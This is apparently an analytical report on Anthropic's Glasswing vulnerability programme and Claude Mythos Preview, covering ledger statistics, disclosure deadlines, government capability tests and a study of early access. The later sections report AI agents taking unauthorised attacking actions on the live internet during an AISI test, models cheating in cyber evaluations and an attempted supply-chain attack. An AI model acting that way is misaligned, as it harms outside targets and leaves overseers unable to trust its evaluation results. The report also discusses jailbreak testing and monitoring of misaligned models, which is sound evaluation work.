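The calculation is sound only if the 1,752 resemble the 4,450 that nobody had checked. If reviewers had picked them at random, the margin of error would be only about 120 flaws either way. But Anthropic gave priority to the findings that looked most severe, and it didn't describe the sample as random. If the most convincing reports went first, the rest would do worse:

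| Share of the unchecked findings that prove serious | Total serious flaws |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4,654 |
| 62.4%, as Anthropic assumed | about 3,870 |
| 40% | 2,874 |
| 20% | 1,984 |

In later reviews, the share of findings that firms judged real didn't fall as they checked thousands more. This is mildly reassuring, because the share probably would have fallen if the early findings had been chosen because they were the strongest. But it is weak evidence about severity, which the model is known to overrate.

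Maintainers are also stricter than the firms about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, while the firms agreed with 69% for the flaws they judged real. Using the maintainers' 56% lowers the estimate from nearly 3,900 to about 3,150. Even this may be too high, because maintainers usually publish a rating only for flaws they think deserve an advisory.

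Anthropic could largely settle the matter by asking its firms to review 400 of the unchecked findings, chosen at random. That would give the share of serious flaws to within about five percentage points, and would take far fewer reviews than the 6,376 the firms have already done.

### 217 fixes or 629

VulnCheck's main criticism in November was that seven months of Glasswing had produced just 217 fixes, which it called "a staggering failure". The dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date. Both numbers come from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch. According to KIberblick, the 629 include the 217.

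Part of the gap probably comes from Anthropic's delay in publishing the details of flaws. Under the policy in force in November, it generally waited 45 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. During that period, a flaw would count as patched on the dashboard but still be listed as "disclosed" in the ledger.

But the waiting period can't fully explain why the ledger listed fewer fixes than the dashboard. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202 fixes. By 2 November all of those patches were more than 45 days old, yet the ledger still showed only 217 fixes. Either Anthropic had fallen behind with the ledger, or it was holding back details for other reasons. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, had noted an earlier delay in June, when ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed, though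 he also called the ledger "a meaningful first step".

VulnCheck is therefore wrong to say that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 between the same two updates. The figure of 217 also seems too low, because VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. Some of those may come from other projects, and a CVE doesn't guarantee a fix, but it would be surprising if fewer than half had been fixed.

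The better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched is 629, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic about the 412 of those flaws that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed. Anthropic said in May that it was using Claude to look for patches released without an advisory. It could clear up much of the confusion by adding a ledger status for flaws that are patched but still secret.

VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, which is more attractive to customers who believe that most reported flaws don't matter. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, and its regular checks have exposed gaps in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, asked Anthropic to respond to VulnCheck's analysis but had no answer by publication.

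### The correction for duplicates

Three of the dashboard's totals fell between 2 October and 2 November: all reports to maintainers, direct reports, and reports that maintainers had acknowledged. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,654.

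The duplicates seem to have been mainly among the direct reports. On 8 October Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 reports without review, but by 2 November it counted only 3,225, a drop roughly the size of the correction. Outside firms would probably have caught many of these duplicates, so skipping the review appears to have made extra work for volunteers who were already short of time.

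VulnCheck misreads the duplicates as proof of its earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. If a finding matches a flaw that was already known, Anthropic marks it as withdrawn. VulnCheck's other work offers better evidence for the warning. By September it had identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

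The correction also raised the reported patch rate, which would be about 9% instead of 12.4% if Anthropic still counted the 1,654 duplicates as reports. Removing them was right, since a maintainer needs to fix a bug only once, but the change in method affects comparisons between the November rate and earlier ones.

### Why there are so few patches

In June, Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". He objected most to Anthropic withholding details, which he summed up as "trust us". Anthropic has since published details of many more findings. By November, anyone could look up about 95 of the dashboard's CVEs, which affect software such as Linux, OpenSSL and LibreOffice. His complaint still applies to the thousands of entries that remain sealed.

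Anthropic's explanation in May that most reports were still within their 90 days is much weaker now, because the 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May all passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39% of the flaws would have been fixed by November. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, but more time alone has clearly not solved the problem.

Strong evidence supports Anthropic's other main explanation, that maintainers are overloaded. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that all of cURL's key maintainers felt strained and overloaded, and that the project had to act to survive. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit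 minor flaws. Public reporting also lets anyone read the 45 OSS Scanner reports and the maintainers' verdicts, which is a much better check than a hash.

According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring, and the harder problem now is that good reports are overwhelming maintainers. Anthropic is only one source of these reports. cURL has received hundreds in recent months, all of which involved AI to some extent.

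Anthropic has a similar bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000. OSS Scanner avoids this backlog by leaving maintainers to check the findings. That is reasonable for a project with time to spare, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with their serious reports. cURL signed up, but Stenberg said it might reconsider after seeing how trivial most of the findings were.

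Whether a flaw gets patched is also weaker evidence about minor findings than about serious ones. A maintainer who leaves a theoretical bug alone to fix a dangerous one makes a good decision that still lowers the patch rate. A separate rate for flaws that the maintainers themselves rate as serious would be more informative. Anthropic added filters that allow something close to this, although maintainers have rated only some of the findings.

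### Shorter deadlines from January

More of the ledger should soon become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The window falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch, instead of 45, before publishing the technical details. The main reason, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), is that AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users for less time.

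Google's Project Zero, whose 90-day deadline has long been a model for others, announced a new policy three days before Anthropic did. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. She argues that the usual delay between releasing a patch and publishing the details no longer makes sense, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

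Anthropic's change also gives maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws in its backlog that have passed the old deadline, and from January Anthropic will publish those still unfixed, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). Outsiders will then be able to compare many more documents with their hashes and judge whether the flaws are serious. Attackers will also be able to read the documents, in some cases before a fix exists.

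## What independent testers found and what partners do not test

Britain's AISI and the American CAISI directly tested how much Mythos Preview would help someone break into a network, which a list of flaws can't show. They gave the model tasks with known solutions.

### Attacks on simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its exercises from those a data analyst might manage to those that normally require more than ten years of security experience. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at the top level. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

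Each exercise tests a narrow skill, so AISI also builds whole networks for models to attack. The 32-step attack takes place on one of these, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

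The network was an easy target. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The designers had also ensured that a route to full control existed. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access, but couldn't tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

In other respects the test probably understated the model's ability. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model's results were still improving up to that limit. AISI also seems to have tested a weaker version than the partners were using. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that went to Glasswing's members in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute later received a newer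 version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a network with industrial control equipment that the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

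AISI's shorter exercises have become too easy to show the limits of the best models. Only six of them would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. So AISI can tell that the model handles such tasks reliably, but not how much longer a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

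### Building exploits for known flaws

CAISI's best-known scores for Mythos Preview come from ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a version of Chrome's V8 engine that contains a known flaw, along with the patch that later fixed it. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. For each of the test's 41 flaws, a program checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code and crashing V8 to running any code the attacker wants. CAISI's score is the percentage of these abilities that the model demonstrated.

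In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI was mainly assessing, scored 21.4. The standard errors were about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw, which is a large part of a real attack. Its average scores can also mislead, since a model earns points for crashes that an attacker might have little use for. The gap between models is much wider for complete attacks. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

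The flaws are public, so a model might have read about some of them in training, but at least one result is hard to explain that way. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 flaw whose known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had discussed the same plan of attack in private and dismissed it as too complex.

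CAISI also ran CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, on which GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, solving 70.5% to its 65.6%. The standard errors are nearly three points each, so the two models may be equally good at such challenges. When Mosk describes Mythos Preview's lead as wide, he quotes CAISI's ExploitBench scores but not its CTF-Archive results.

ExploitGym, another academic benchmark, covers more software, with 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. In the basic version, the model has two hours to turn each flaw into a working exploit, with some of the usual protections switched off. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. According to Mosk, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, which put it much closer to Mythos Preview than it was on complete attacks in ExploitBench.

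Mythos Preview broke into another 69 of the ExploitGym targets through a flaw other than the assigned one. The benchmark's main score excludes these because the model didn't complete the assigned task. An attacker could use any flaw that works, so the total of 226, which includes them, may be a better measure of the danger.

### Results for newer models

By summer, publicly available models had largely caught up on these tests. UK AISI and CAISI reported in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, updated on 12 August, that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, about as often as the newer version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on that network, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

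The latest ExploitBench scores are harder to compare. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reproduces OpenAI's figures of 78% for Mythos 5, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure for Mythos Preview is 17 points higher than CAISI's, a gap as large as the lead CAISI measured over GPT-5.5. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own software, and a different set-up or scoring method could account for much of the gap. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models in the joint assessment. Comparing that with CAISI's earlier 57.2 for Mythos Preview would probably exaggerate the progress since April.

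Chinese developers kept catching up. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on that test but trailed both on ExploitBench. Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners and held back the public weights for two weeks, which was too short a head start to help, by the earlier calculation.

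### Can public models find the same flaws?

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from known flaws, whereas the partners mostly used Mythos Preview to find new ones. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), a University College London study from May, tested whether other models could find six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos or that very probably came from it. Three were in the video software FFmpeg, and there was one each in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux. Each model had three attempts at each flaw and received the file that contained it (both files for FreeBSD), but no description of what was wrong.

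GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in five of its 18 attempts, the model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt at it and one of the FFmpeg flaws twice. No model found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The models usually reported other suspicious-looking code in the file, and the study doesn't establish how many of those findings were real flaws.

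This is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead than it first appears, even though the other models had already been told where to look, because David and Gervais didn't run Mythos Preview under the same tight conditions. The models could read code but not freely run the program to test a guess, and each stage ended after 15 minutes. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $3.40 each, while Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs at up to $20 each. A model with a one in ten chance of finding a flaw on each attempt will miss it in three straight attempts 73% of the time.

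The choice of flaws also favours Mythos, because Mythos had found all of them. A fair test would include flaws that other models had found and Mythos had missed, such as the six that AISLE found in cURL after Mythos found none. The description of the method also lists "Claude Opus 4.7" but gives the technical name of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. If the technical name is correct, the study compared Mythos with a Claude model about a year older than the one it lists.

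Two security companies reached opposite conclusions from similar experiments. AISLE argued that smaller, cheaper models could identify the same bugs as Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes AISLE's test as flawed and prefers one by Semgrep. Semgrep gave leading public models the same environment as Mythos, without hints, and they failed to identify the bugs. AISLE's follow-up found the simpler FreeBSD bug but not the one in OpenBSD. This roughly agrees with the university study, in which a public model could find the FreeBSD bug but not the OpenBSD one.

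### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The size of the lead over GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Who ran Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, attempts completed (newer Mythos version) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| ExploitBench, average score | 57.2% | 40.7% | CAISI |
| ExploitBench, flaws with a complete attack | 21 of 41 | 2 of 41 | Anthropic |
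| ExploitGym, working exploits | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 | Anthropic |
| CTF-Archive, challenges solved | 65.6% | 70.5% | CAISI |

AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones is one higher than the two in ten that Axios had reported.

Mythos Preview clearly led at completing an attack on V8, but it had no measurable lead on shorter puzzles. By Epoch AI's measure, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the long-term trend, which put it four or five months behind Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's lead over models on general sale didn't last that long. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and it went on general sale on 9 July, three months after Glasswing's launch.

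There is much less evidence on finding flaws, the partners' main task. These tests do not fully support Schneier's claim that other models found the flaws just as well, nor would they support a claim that only Mythos could have found them. The equal-budget comparison that Mozilla could run on Firefox would help settle whether other models can match Mythos at this task.

### What independence means here

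AISI is a government institute with no shares in Anthropic, but it depends on developers for access to their models. The publications list on AISI's website describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". AISI also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers decide whether AISI gets a model, which version it gets and how long it has for testing. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to partners without prior testing by AISI, the institute had no public power to insist on testing it first.

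An institute that wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. There is no sign that AISI softened its findings about Mythos, and it later published a report that embarrassed both AISI and Anthropic. Delay or a missing test is a more likely problem, and outsiders would not notice either one unless somebody told them.

Some dependence on the developer also improves the tests. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that lacked the separate systems that block dangerous requests. Without the developers' help, its results would have reflected the models' refusals as well as their skill.

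The academic benchmarks are less independent, because Anthropic supported both ExploitBench and ExploitGym and ran Mythos Preview on them itself. It gave the ExploitBench team all its results and transcripts to verify, which makes fabrication very unlikely but can't prove that there were no other runs. ExploitGym also had contributors from other developers, OpenAI and Google. The best reassurance comes from CAISI, which ran its own version of ExploitBench and also ranked Mythos Preview first, though by a smaller margin than the count of complete attacks suggests.

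A high score advertises Anthropic's model, but it also supports the argument that the model is too dangerous for general release. A sceptic can find a commercial motive in either use of the score.

### Who tests what

How much a model helps attackers, how strong its safeguards are and whether the model itself misbehaves all matter to the public, but partners cover these questions mostly by accident. Outside reviewers in the table include academics and METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety arguments.

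| | Finding flaws | Help to attackers | Strength of safeguards | The model's own misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Their main work, on real products | Some exploits against their own code | Refusals that get in the way of legitimate work | Only what they happen to notice |
| Government institutes | Exercises with planted or known flaws | Simulated networks and exploit tests | Attempts to get past refusals and filters | Simulations and study of test records |
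| Outside reviewers | Rediscovery tests | Exploit benchmarks | Review of the developer's monitoring | Review of the developer's evidence |
| Developer | Its own searches | Tests before release | Tests, and records of attempted misuse | Tests, and records of training and internal use |

Partners can show that the model finds dangerous flaws, but not how much it would help a beginner or how much longer an attack would take without it. AISI's network tests come closer to measuring these effects because the model has to work without guidance.

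Partners usually encounter safeguards while doing legitimate work, which shows them little about how well those safeguards stop malicious users. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's refusals were inconsistent, but it wasn't trying to get the model to do something malicious. CAISI tests this by sending a model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, first unmodified and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. It also measures how long a model keeps working on an exploit before it refuses or is blocked. GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when the request didn't mention a malicious purpose.

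CAISI ran those safeguard tests on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other publicly available models, but not on Mythos Preview. It therefore scored how well Mythos Preview attacks V8, but not how easily a dishonest customer could get past the model's restrictions. This is a serious gap because dozens of companies were using the model.

### An attack by the models under test

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents tried to attack real people and organisations during an ordinary AISI cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had connected the agents to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm.

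The UK's AISI gave the agents a security challenge to solve. In ten of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are not a reliable measure of the models' relative danger, because one run can contain several actions and AISI may have run one model more often than the other. Still, 8% of runs is far too many when nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders.

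A partner's engineers, by contrast, usually run the model on their own code and can keep the safety filters on, so the July figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave at a bank.

AISI followed up on 23 October with an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (attacking a target through software it relies on). In simulations AISI had published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In July, AISI had announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can get credit for a skill it didn't use, so cheating can make both the safety findings and the capability scores harder to interpret.

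### What METR learned from withheld material

METR reviews the evidence and reasoning behind a developer's claim that its models are safe, and sometimes needs unpublished material to do so. In March, for example, METR (2026) based a review on an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

Such access helps the public even if the details stay secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether the companies hid the worst findings.

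METR had a harder case in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation on LessWrong, describes the report as a 186-page document covering three main dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low.

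METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

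Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and those examples led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public version was true, someone who read only that version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. No Glasswing partner could have corrected that impression from its own work.

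A low rating that depends on a model's limited abilities also needs frequent checking. Anthropic's assessment described the situation as of July, and METR's review appeared three months later. If a new model is much more capable, the main reason for the rating may no longer hold, and the rating would have to depend more on the safeguards that METR found less convincing.

Reviewers like METR also depend on developers' staff being willing to talk to them. On 9 October, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, an account they dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

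## The measured effects of early access

Partners have reported what they found with Claude Mythos Preview, and testers have measured how well it performs on set tasks, but neither the reports nor the tests show what the partners would have found without it. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, estimated this in November by comparing companies that had the model with companies that couldn't get it.

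### How the comparison works

Mosk counts 13 firms as having access: the twelve launch partners and IBM. His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from access throughout. Most are small, and five companies, including Huawei and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. He also compares the 13 with 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. That comparison stops in May 2026 because Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations in June without naming them.

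The data cover all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, and another 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database. Mosk assigns each flaw to the company whose product it affects, regardless of who found it.

Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a company published 20 flaws a month before it got the model and 50 afterwards, while a company without the model went from 8 to 10. The first company's count grew by a factor of 2.5 and the second's by a factor of 1.25. Dividing 2.5 by 1.25 gives 2, so the estimate is that access doubled the number of flaws published. Mosk does this with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The method assumes that both companies' counts would have grown at the same rate without the model.

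The monthly comparisons start from February 2026, the last month before the launch partners had the model. The partners' disclosures were already rising in March, during early access, but the main estimate counts March as a month before access. This probably makes the effect look slightly smaller than it was.

### More disclosures, with no slower fixes

Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access published about 120% more flaws after they got the model, or about 36 more per firm each month. With only 13 such firms, the true rise could be anywhere from about 40% to 240%.

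The raw average for the 13 firms rose even more, from 29 flaws a month to 116. Microsoft and Google dominate that average, since each published around 600 a month or more from June to September. Mosk's main estimate gives CrowdStrike, which publishes almost none, the same weight as Microsoft. JPMorganChase had no CVEs in the period, so the study can't show the model's effect at a bank.

The number of high-impact flaws grew about two and a half times, so minor bugs don't explain the rise. Memory errors, which AI finds most easily because they crash a program, roughly doubled, but so did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The firms also weren't just clearing out old reports, since the number of flaws published more than 90 days after getting a CVE number hardly changed.

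To see whether the extra work slowed repairs, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor about a flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. A vendor overwhelmed by its own discoveries would probably take longer to fix these flaws, but the firms with access didn't. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also passed fixes on to users as fast as before, in a median of one day.

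The firms with access were already slow to fix flaws before the launch, however, fixing only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. That is much slower than the two-week average Anthropic gave for serious bugs found by its model. The measures also cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and published, so they wouldn't show a growing number of unfixed ones.

### What happened to outside researchers

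Published flaws from in-house teams at the 13 firms rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. Mosk considers this increase the most direct evidence that the model produced new discoveries, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Outsiders' reports tripled from 18 a month to 54, a larger absolute increase. Some of those outsiders worked for other companies with access, but reports from individuals with no known employer also tripled, and independent researchers didn't have Mythos Preview. Public AI tools or greater interest in these products probably explain much of that increase.

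Another of Mosk's main results comes from following the 7,237 outside researchers credited in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. This is compatible with the overall increase in outside reports because most of that increase came from newcomers, whom this part of the study leaves out.

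The 57% decline is also small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on these firms' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw each every two years. Those who had specialised completely reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop altogether. Mosk's explanation is that they moved to code where they didn't have to compete with a vendor's own AI search. If so, users of that other code benefited too.

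Part of the fall might have happened anyway. A researcher who had an unusually good 2024 on Microsoft's code would probably have found less there later, even without Mythos Preview. Mosk tried to limit this problem by tracking researchers only from January 2025, but the researchers' monthly results at the 13 firms still declined gradually during that year.

Bug bounty rules changed during the same period. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how organisers tried to limit the large number of poor AI-written reports. In March Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. In May GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began requiring a working demonstration of every bug. Stricter rules at a firm with access could explain a move from one vendor's code to another's,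 but rules that apply everywhere can't.

In Oyama and colleagues' mathematical model, such rules save a vendor money on checking reports but increase the damage from attacks, because they deter researchers and not attackers. A vendor whose own AI search drives researchers away runs a similar risk if the AI misses flaws they would have found.

### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share can fall even if attackers are just as successful as before, so the drop is not clear evidence that defenders benefited.

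The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when the number they exploit stays the same. If companies publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If AI search then triples the number published to 3,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops below 0.5%.

Mosk's counts fit this explanation. The 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The number didn't measurably change relative to the 26 large firms outside China. He couldn't rely on the Chinese firms for this comparison because attackers had exploited only eight of their flaws that quickly.

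Figures for the wider market show that the share of published flaws that are exploited can be misleading. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports data from Cisco's threat research unit. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. By that measure, the exploited share fell by a third even though more flaws were exploited. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows the two counts side by side without dividing one by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

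*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also found little change in early attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. The report isn't an independent check on Mosk, because both use VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws.

Zero-days, which in this kind of data means flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public, should be a better test of whether defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, because attackers lose the chance to use a flaw if a company finds and fixes it first. The chance that a newly published flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the other large firms. But the number of zero-days, about four a month across the 13 firms, didn't measurably change.

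The share of zero-days falls almost automatically when companies start scanning their own code. Companies often discover zero-days by noticing an attack, while scans mostly find flaws that nobody is exploiting. The results therefore suggest that the model found flaws attackers weren't exploiting, but they don't show that it prevented any exploitation.

It may also be too early to tell, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The numbers are also small, so the 95% margin of error on Mosk's estimate includes anything from a 73% fall in zero-days to an 84% rise. He writes that his counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true for flaws exploited within three months but not for those exploited within one month, where the margin extends to 2.6 times the earlier number. He calls the fall in the share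 "suggestive rather than established", which seems right.

The extra flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a widely used measure of how likely a flaw is to be attacked, and the number with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures. Perhaps attackers could work on only a limited number at once. If so, AI might remove that limit. Google reported in May that it had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

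### How well the design holds up

The estimated rise in disclosures depends a lot on the comparison:

| Comparison or check | Estimated rise |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| Leaving out Google, the firm that raises the estimate most | 100% |
| Allowing the firms with access their own trend since 2024 | 99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | 90% |
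| Separating out a change from February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out | 63% |
| The 26 large firms outside China, until May | 40% |
| A pretend launch in April 2025 | None |

Anthropic chose large companies with strong security teams, and these companies might have pulled ahead of Chinese router makers even without early access. The pretend launch is reassuring on this point, as is the lack of a significant difference in trends in the months before access. But these checks can't rule out other causes that appeared in spring 2026.

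Other AI models are the most obvious confounder. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Chinese firms couldn't use that either, while Palo Alto Networks used several American models. The comparison with Chinese firms is therefore closer to a measure of the benefit of access to American AI in general. Mosk adjusts for one earlier model, Opus 4.6, but this may remove too much, because it also attributes March's rise to Opus when partners already had Mythos Preview. He makes no similar adjustment for models released after the launch.

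The large firms outside China could use the public American models, so comparing with them comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos Preview. But that comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, when the effect relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller. The group also includes Cloudflare, which was using Mythos Preview by May, and Oracle, which may have been using it too. Having users in the comparison group would make the effect look smaller. The rise due to Mythos Preview alone was therefore probably more than 40% but well below 120%.

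China's disclosure rules could also have skewed the comparison. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers can't publish details before a fix exists. If the government had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the partners' rise would have looked larger. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products.

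VulDB, an independent body that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. This unusual drop would have exaggerated the partners' lead for a while. The average Chinese firm also published only about 0.6 flaws a month before the launch, so many of them started near zero. The result for the 27 named firms is more convincing because they are larger.

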